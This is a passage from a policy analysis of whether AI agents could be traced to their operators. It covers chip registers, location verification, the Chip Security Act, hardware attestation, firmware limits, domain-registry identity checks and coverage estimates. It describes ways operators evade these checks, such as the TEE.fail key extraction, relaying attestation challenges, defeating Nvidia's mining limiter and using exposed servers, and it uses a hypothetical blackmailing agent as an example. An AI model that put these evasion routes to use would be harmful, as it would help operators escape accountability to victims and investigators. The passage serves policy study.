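If owners replaced a fifth of these machines every year, about half would still be in use three years after registration began (0.8³ = 51%). Anyone who wanted to avoid the register would need only one of them and could buy it second-hand.

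### Reporting where a chip is

The second mechanism was designed to catch smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed version. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

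maximum distance (km) = 300 × delay (milliseconds) ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

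Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, two people told Reuters.

The method gives too little information to trace an agent. It locates a known chip to within a few hundred kilometres, but police investigating a threatening email need to find out which chip was involved. Even an exact address would only lead them to a building.

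#### The Chip Security Act

House lawmakers introduced their version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public on 4 December.

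The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Commerce could choose signals from the chip itself or accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require these audits to be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them.

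The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) defines covered chips by export-control class, chiefly 3A090. That class generally starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for some data-centre chips. It includes the H100 and, at about 6,700, the RTX 5090, which is why Nvidia made a slower version of that card for China. The DGX Spark, at about 2,000, and ordinary laptops appear to fall outside the class. The bill may therefore cover some gaming cards shipped abroad, unless the final text exempts them, but it doesn't cover chips sold and used within the United States.

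If the Lisbon firm owned an RTX 5090, the check would confirm only that the card was not in China. According to Rehman, the bill also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end-user of every exported advanced chip. This is the closest the bill comes to a register of owners.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November the company announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring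 software, which can track processors for US government audits. This rule covers companies that rent out chips but not people with a single card at home.

### Proving facts about a machine

Attestation comes closer to meeting an identity duty because the machine can present the proof to a website while the agent is acting. An exchange between a website and the firm's laptop would work as follows.

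1. **Key.** When the maker produces the security chip, it puts a private key inside that the chip is designed never to release. The maker uses a key of its own to sign a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Challenge.** The website sends the laptop a new random number, so that the laptop can't reuse an old answer.
3. **Measurement.** While the laptop starts up, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next one, called a hash, and passes it to the security chip before starting it. The chip combines the fingerprints in a register: new value = hash(old value, next fingerprint). If anyone has altered or reordered the software, the final value is different.
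4. **Signature.** The security chip signs the final value together with the website's random number.
5. **Check.** The website checks the signature with the chip's public key, and the certificate with the maker's. It then compares the final value with a list of software it accepts.

If everything matches, the check confirms that a genuine chip just produced the statement and that the machine started with approved software. It doesn't show who owns the laptop or who gave the agent its task, so a stolen laptop would produce the same result.

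The website may not learn anything about the agent either. On a typical PC, the measurements end once the operating system has loaded, before the harness starts. The firm could set up the laptop to measure the harness too, but a harness has the same fingerprint whether it is collecting an invoice or blackmailing a shop, because the difference is in the instructions and the model's output.

An operator could also cheat by running the agent on one machine and passing the website's challenge to another. To prevent this, the measured software can create a fresh key, include it in the signed statement and use it for the connection to the website. The website can then confirm that it is connected to the machine that produced the proof.

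Protecting the proof from the machine's owner is harder. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which cloud customers don't have but owners of home computers always have.

#### Which chips support it

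| Hardware | Support for attestation | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 data-centre GPUs | Yes | The GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware |
| Recent AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon server processors | Yes, on models with confidential computing | Which software a sealed virtual machine started with |
| PCs built for Windows 11 | Yes, through a security module that Windows 11 requires | Which software loaded at start-up |
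| Macs with Apple's own chips | Yes, mainly for Macs that an organisation manages | The Mac is genuine, with details such as its serial number and system version |
| Nvidia GeForce gaming GPUs, such as the RTX 5090 | Nvidia has not offered the data-centre feature on them | Nothing comparable |

Most recent personal computers can therefore prove something about themselves, even when the gaming GPU that runs the model can't.

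The Mac row shows how attestation could help identify a person. If an employer records which employee has which Mac, a verified serial number identifies the employee, and attestation makes that number hard to fake. A government would need the register of buyers described above to do the same for every household, and would have to keep it accurate through every gift and resale.

### Limiting what a chip will do

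Firmware could in principle refuse to run a model, or run it slowly, unless the owner had registered. It would check some signs of what the chip is doing against the maker's rule. This would work only if the firmware could recognise the forbidden work from those signs.

Nvidia tried this with cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, Ethereum miners, who earned coins by performing calculations, were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia released the RTX 3060, which was meant to detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. It also sold separate cards for miners.

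The limit began to fail within about a month, when Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver without it. Nvidia still extended the limit to new production of other cards in May 2021. Mining programs had restored around 70% of full speed by that August and removed the limit completely by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia then dropped the limit.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining held in part for about 15 months. Conditions were fairly good, because mining repeats one distinctive calculation and Nvidia controlled both the card and its driver. An AI agent's calculations have no such pattern. Miners had a strong financial reason to break the limit, but one skilled person could defeat a similar limit on open-weight models by publishing a workaround.

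A general speed limit wouldn't help much either. If firmware halved the speed of the MacBook in the earlier example, the 400-token blackmail email would take 28 seconds to write instead of 14. The limit would also slow down every honest user.

Scher and colleagues suggest adding tracking firmware to chips already in use and bundling it with security updates to encourage people to install it, but they point out that owners can decline to update. They adopt an earlier estimate that chip controls able to withstand a state's secret attempts to break them would take two to five years to develop.

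American law is not moving toward chips that limit AI agents. The Chip Security Act must not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. The bill would therefore give the Commerce Department no basis for ordering such limits.

### Offering proof in exchange for access

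Attestation may be more useful if it is optional. A website could give more access to visitors who prove something about their device, and let the agent's owner decide whether to provide that proof.

Since 2022, websites have been able to check that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device. A website that suspects a visitor is a bot can ask for a Private Access Token instead of showing a puzzle. The iPhone or Mac proves to Apple that it is genuine, and Apple vouches for it to another company, such as Cloudflare, which issues the token. The website doesn't learn which device it was, and Apple doesn't learn which website asked. The token doesn't prove that a human is present, so an agent using the browser on a genuine Mac could get one too.

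Device checks could help with operators who use many accounts. If a site allowed ten accounts per device, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need 1,000 devices, which would cost $300,000 at $300 for a used one. Unverified email accounts cost almost nothing. Criminals already keep racks of phones for this kind of work, but the expense would deter many others.

To make an agent traceable, its owner would also have to prove who they are. An intermediary of the kind Chan and colleagues suggest could check the Lisbon firm's identity once and link it to a key in the laptop's security chip. The agent would use that key to sign in to websites, and a court could later order the intermediary to reveal the firm's name. The firm might accept this in return for being able to use its bank's website. But sending the blackmail email requires only a webmail account, so the operator could avoid the identity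 check by choosing a webmail company that doesn't ask for proof.

#### Privacy

Each security chip has its own key. If websites could see that key, they could track a machine across the internet, and the owner couldn't delete the key like a cookie. Cryptographers have designed signatures that show a chip is a genuine product of its maker without revealing which chip it is. These signatures protect the owner well, but they also remove the information police would need to identify the machine.

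An intermediary would keep that information, but its list of people and their devices would attract thieves and governments. Chan and colleagues' warning about whistleblowers applies strongly here, because people often use their laptops to write things they would not say under their own names.

#### Control of one's own computer

Whoever writes the list of approved software has power over what people can run. In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request a signed assessment of a visitor's device and software. Critics, including the browser maker Mozilla, objected that sites could use it to block unusual browsers and operating systems. Google abandoned the proposal that November.

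Agents would make this problem worse, because so many people write or modify their own harnesses. If the Lisbon firm changed an open-source harness to ask for approval before sending any email, the agent would be safer, but its fingerprint would no longer be on anybody's list. The firm could decline to prove anything as long as enough websites still admitted its agent, but if banks, webmail companies and shops all required proof, the system would be compulsory in practice.

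Governments have a similar worry about foreign chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes China's internet regulator as saying that US experts had found location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not the accusation was sincere, buyers who distrust such features have a reason to choose chips without them, and identity checks that depend on those features would not work on those chips.

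## How much agent activity provider checks would cover

Checks built into chips and laptops would identify few people, so an identity duty would have to work mainly through companies that supply computing over a network. How much they could trace depends on three numbers for each route: the share of agent activity that uses it, the chance that the customer record is true, and the chance that an investigator can bind an act to that customer. Multiplying the three gives the traceable activity on one route, and adding up the routes gives the total:

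coverage = sum over all routes of (share × chance the record is true × chance of binding)

### A worked estimate

"Activity" here means acts that affect somebody else, such as sending an email or placing an order. Nobody publishes counts of these acts by route, so every figure in the table is an illustrative guess. Each act counts once, according to where the model runs. The table assumes that every provider has an identity duty and that agents carry no labels.

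| Route | Share of activity | Record is true | Act can be bound | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model over an API | 70% | 90% | 30% | 18.9% |
| Open-weight model at an inference host | 15% | 90% | 20% | 2.7% |
| Rented server or GPU | 8% | 80% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Peer-to-peer network | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Own machine | 6% | No record | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | About 24% |

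Closed models get the largest share of agent activity because most mainstream agent products use them, even though open-weight models handle most agent tokens on OpenRouter. Tying activity to a model vendor or host is harder than tying it to a rented server, because the evidence often identifies a server's address but not the company that ran the model.

Binding affects coverage most in this example. Coverage would rise from 24% to 83% if investigators could bind every act on the four routes that have providers. It would reach only 27% if every customer record were true, and 26% if everyone on peer-to-peer networks and private machines switched to closed models. The binding rate for closed models alone makes a large difference, with coverage at 12% if investigators can bind a tenth of those acts and 43% if they can bind six-tenths.

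An identity duty only makes more of the records true. Many customers already give their real names or pay with their own cards, so this comparison assumes that without a duty the records are true for 70% of closed-model activity, 60% at hosts, 50% on rented machines and 30% on peer-to-peer networks. The next table compares coverage with and without the duty. Its second row also assumes that closed-model vendors and hosts issue session identifiers, which raise binding to 70% on both routes.

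| | No identity duty | Identity duty on every provider |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 18% | 24% |
| Session identifiers at vendors and hosts | 42% | 56% |

The duty adds 6 percentage points without session identifiers and 14 with them, because a verified name is more useful when someone can connect it to an action. The identifiers add more than the duty does, but only if most operators leave them on.

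These are averages for all agents. An operator who gives a false name probably also hides the agent's address and removes its label, so coverage of deliberately harmful agents would be much lower.

### What happened when domain registries checked identities

The estimate also assumes that nobody switches to another way of running agents when the checks begin. China and Denmark both tightened identity checks on people who register domain names, which provides some evidence on whether such checks make people switch. Each domain ending, such as .cn or .dk, has a registry that lists its names and sets the conditions for getting one.

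#### China from 2009

For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers needed few documents. Spammers bought many .cn names as throwaway addresses to stay ahead of blocklists. On 14 December 2009 the registry, CNNIC, began to require written applications with supporting documents and stopped accepting individuals, according to the law firm Orrick's note *China Strengthening Domain Name Registration* (2010).

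Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked what the spammers did next. They collected links from three spam feeds between November 2009 and March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domains. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. They turned to Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used before, and by mid-January were registering about as many names there as they previously had under .cn. They kept using the .cn names they already had for about six weeks, and the total volume of spam did not change.

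Before the rules, .cn names appeared in around 40% of spam with links, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies*. Russia planned a similar policy from 1 April 2010, according to Krebs on Security, which expected the spammers to move again. But in August, .ru names still made up a third of the distinct domains that the security company M86 saw in spam, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

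Most other .cn holders do not seem to have moved the same way. CNNIC's *The 27th Statistical Report on Internet Development in China* shows that .cn lost 9.1 million names during 2010, while registrants in China gained 0.95 million under .com, .net and .org. That is about one name gained for every ten lost, and ordinary growth may explain some of the gain. Many of the lost names were probably worth little. CENTR's *EVOLUTION OF .CN REGISTRATIONS*, a short history from the association of European national registries, describes them as mainly illicit. It adds that registrations began to recover in 2011, helped by a change that let individuals register with personal identity documents.

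Other factors besides the identity rules also contributed to the fall in .cn registrations. The lowest price for a .cn name rose to 69 yuan, about $10. Domain Name Wire (2011) reports that .cn registrations had peaked in February 2009, well before the new rules, and that China stopped overseas registrars from registering .cn names in January 2010.

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the price could have mattered. It studied about 28,000 domains registered by phishers, using blocklists from August 2023 to January 2024, and compared registrars and domain endings on 73 features. Strict registration restrictions were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains, and each dollar off the price with 49% more. If that price effect held over a ten-dollar increase, the increase alone would cut malicious registrations by a factor of more than 50 (1.49¹⁰ ≈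 54). This calculation stretches a recent statistical model well beyond its purpose, but price could plausibly explain much of the spammers' departure from .cn.

The 63% figure is better evidence that restrictions deter abusers, although these restrictions include limits on region or profession as well as identity checks. Nosyk and colleagues also found 401% more malicious domains at registrars that let software register names or open accounts. Cloud companies that let agents open their own accounts may attract abuse in the same way.

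#### Denmark from 2017

In November 2017 the .dk registry began to require Danish customers to prove their identity with the national digital ID. It gave each foreign applicant a risk score, according to *Increase trust* (2018), a presentation by DIFO, the body then responsible for .dk. Applicants with no sign of risk didn't have to send identity documents. Low-risk applicants could use the name at once but had to send documents within 30 days, and high-risk applicants had to send them before they could use the name. By June 2018 the registry had removed 3,816 names because the holders had not documented their identity.

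The registry was looking for scam shops, which sold counterfeit goods or collected card details. DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports 3,075 suspected scam shops in November 2017 (6.73% of active .dk web shops) and 475 at the end of March 2018. After the registry further tightened its checks on foreigners, about 50 remained, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

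| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All .cn names | 13.46 million (December 2009) | 4.35 million (December 2010) |
| Chinese registrants' names under .com, .net and .org | 3.36 million (December 2009) | 4.31 million (December 2010) |
| Suspected scam shops under .dk | 3,075 (November 2017) | 475 (March 2018), then about 50 |

The Danish result is impressive, but the counts come from a study that DIFO commissioned, and courts were also seizing domain names. *We work for safety on the internet*, published by the registry under its current name, Punktum dk, says that fraudulent shops are no longer a significant problem under .dk.

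Whether the shops closed or moved is less clear, because DIFO's figures cover only .dk. In its report on 2025, Punktum dk counted 3,578 domain names that Danish telecoms companies have to block. Only seven were .dk names, while 1,009 were .com, so Danes can still come across many unlawful sites under other endings. But most of these blocks concern copyright, trademarks or gambling, and without a similar count from before 2017, they don't show how many scam shops moved.

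#### Why computing is different

Domain names are much easier to bind than agents. A link in a spam message contains the domain name, so anyone can look up the responsible registry and ask it about the holder. A domain's binding figure in the coverage formula would therefore be close to 100%. An agent's email doesn't name the company that ran its model, so identity checks by computing providers would probably achieve less than the Danish checks did.

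A harmful operator may also lose less by moving. A fake Danish shop loses some credibility when it gives up its .dk address, but a blackmail victim never sees where the agent runs. The operator can also stop using providers altogether, whereas a spammer always needs a domain from some registry.

Moving is harder for ordinary users. A new domain costs a few dollars, but someone who leaves a closed-model company loses access to its model and may have to buy a machine to run a weaker one.

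### The estimate after users move

Suppose that the duty causes 12% of all agent activity to change route, mostly to private machines, as in the following table.

| Route | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model over an API | 70% | 65% |
| Open-weight model at an inference host | 15% | 10% |
| Rented server or GPU | 8% | 6% |
| Peer-to-peer network | 1% | 4% |
| Own machine | 6% | 15% |
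| **Coverage without labels** | **24%** | **21%** |
| **Coverage with session identifiers** | **56%** | **49%** |

Coverage is still higher than the 18% in the example without the duty. About a quarter of the activity that uses providers would have to leave them to erase the gain. Customers might also switch to foreign providers that don't check them, as they could after VPN companies moved their servers out of India in 2022. That would have a similar effect if police could not get the foreign provider's records.

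Some groups of operators move more than the average. In the Chinese case, almost all the spammers moved. Suppose that all operators who intend harm avoid being traced, and that careless operators are as traceable as the average user. If the first group causes a fifth of the harm, the duty covers about 17% of the harm after the shift, or 39% with session identifiers. If it causes four-fifths, the duty covers 4%, or 10% with session identifiers.

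### How many machines a fleet needs

An operator who leaves the providers has to find enough computing elsewhere, which is easy for one agent. A machine running at 50 tokens a second, somewhat faster than the laptop in the earlier estimate, produces 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million tokens a day. If each task takes a million tokens, the machine completes about four tasks a day.

Without batching, 5,000 agents working at the same time at that speed need 5,000 machines. Batching reduces that number. The next table assumes a data-centre GPU can serve ten agents at 50 tokens a second each, and its last row also assumes a model that needs a quarter as much computing per token.

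| Set-up | Agents per machine | Tasks per machine per day | Machines for 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Batching | 10 | 43 | 500 |
| Batching and a cheaper model | 40 | 173 | 125 |

Even 125 H100s are too many for a home, because at full power they draw nearly 90 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary house can supply. At Vast.ai's median price of $1.93 an hour, renting 125 would cost about $5,800 a day, and renting 500 would cost about $23,000. An operator with that many agents therefore needs a data centre or many rented machines, and has to order them from a supplier.

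The number of tasks is less certain than the number of machines. The million tokens per task is an assumption, and an agent that makes 100 tool calls and writes 200 tokens for each would write only 20,000. If the machine could reuse its earlier processing of the agent's history instead of rereading it, and spent nearly all its time writing, it could complete about 216 such tasks a day without batching.

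Some operations that look like fleets are also quite small. At 50 tokens a second, one machine could write all the posts in Puri's disinformation example in a little more than a day. An operator who can't rent enough machines might use other people's exposed Ollama servers, like those SentinelLABS found.

### Large fleets or the few that stay hidden

One position is that checking the operators of large fleets would provide most of the benefit. An operator with 5,000 agents can defraud or harass far more people than an operator with one. Providers can also notice a fleet and check its operator without burdening small customers, much as Egan and Heim proposed for frontier developers. People who run a few agents at home would remain unidentified, but their hardware would limit how much harm they could do.

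This position doesn't require perfect checks. If a marketplace let each unidentified customer rent up to eight GPUs, the operator of a 500-GPU fleet would need 63 accounts. Opening and paying for them would take effort, and a shared payment method or similar login addresses might reveal that one operator controls them.

The opposing position is that a rule could identify 95% of agents and still miss the ones that do most of the serious harm. Someone planning blackmail has more reason than other users to avoid an identity check, and needs only one agent. A single agent that breaks into a hospital may do more damage than thousands that send spam.

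*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives a broader reason to doubt policies that focus on large users. Such policies assume that dangerous AI needs enormous amounts of computing, an assumption Kembery calls "Big Compute". If that is true, governments can watch a few companies, use the size of a training run to predict a model's abilities, and find the data centres because they are large. Kembery argues that small models, open weights, decentralised computing and cheap ways to improve existing models weaken all three advantages. A user might run a dangerous model without crossing a computing threshold.

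In the thesis, Kembery accepts that thresholds will probably remain important for the largest models, and proposes one for decentralised marketplaces. Users could get a certain amount of computing anonymously but would have to identify themselves or state their purpose to get more. Kembery also expects privacy-minded customers to look for another marketplace if one starts checking them. In 2024 such markets were small. Akash, one of the better known, offered 85 A100 GPUs, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

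The fleet example supports Kembery's point that governments would have to keep updating any threshold. A limit of eight GPUs allows 80 unidentified agents with batching and 320 with the model that needs less compute. To keep the number at 80, a regulator would have to lower the limit to two GPUs, which would affect many more honest customers. Kembery warns that, at the extreme, governments would face the impossible task of regulating nearly every device as powerful as a smartphone.

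Much of the disagreement is about how harm is spread among operators. Suppose 10,000 people run one agent each and ten run 5,000 each. The ten large operators run 50,000 of the 60,000 agents, so checking those ten customers covers 83% of agents. If every agent does equal harm, the first position is right. If every operator causes one serious incident, however many agents they run, the same checks cover 0.1% of the harm.

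The first assumption fits spam and mass fraud better, because each extra agent can reach more victims, while the second fits blackmail and break-ins better. Small customers can do serious harm with one agent, so a duty limited to large fleets seems hard to justify as a general answer to unidentified agents, though it may still be worthwhile against mass fraud.

### Data that would help decide

Incident records would help most. For each harmful act, they would need to show where the model ran, how many agents the operator had and whether the operator intended the harm. They should also include cases that investigators failed to trace. Otherwise, easily traced agents would be overrepresented, and identity checks would seem more effective than they are.

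Providers could show how concentrated agent activity is without naming anyone. If inference hosts published the share of tool calls from their largest 1% of accounts, a government could estimate how much activity a threshold would cover. Tool calls are a better measure than tokens because a long internal document can use many tokens without affecting anyone else.

Researchers could measure binding with a blind test. They would run harmless agents on every route under accounts with true names, and give investigators only the evidence a victim would have. The share of agents the investigators traced to the right customer would replace the guesses in the binding column. With 100 agents on a route, a result of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. To obtain records, the investigators would need the legal powers they have in a real case, so the researchers would need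 help from the police and the providers.

Measuring how much activity moves elsewhere requires data from outside the providers that make the checks. Liu and colleagues tracked spam under every domain ending, so they could see that spammers had moved to .ru. They would have missed this if they had counted only .cn names. For agents, researchers would have to track harmful acts on all routes before and after a duty to check began, preferably in one country that introduced the duty and another that didn't.

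Surveys could help predict that movement. Kembery suggests asking who uses decentralised marketplaces, what they use them for, and whether they value the anonymity or mainly want low prices and short contracts. If most customers come for the price, an identity check that takes a few minutes would probably drive few of them away. Customers might be willing to give their names but not say what their work is for, or the reverse.
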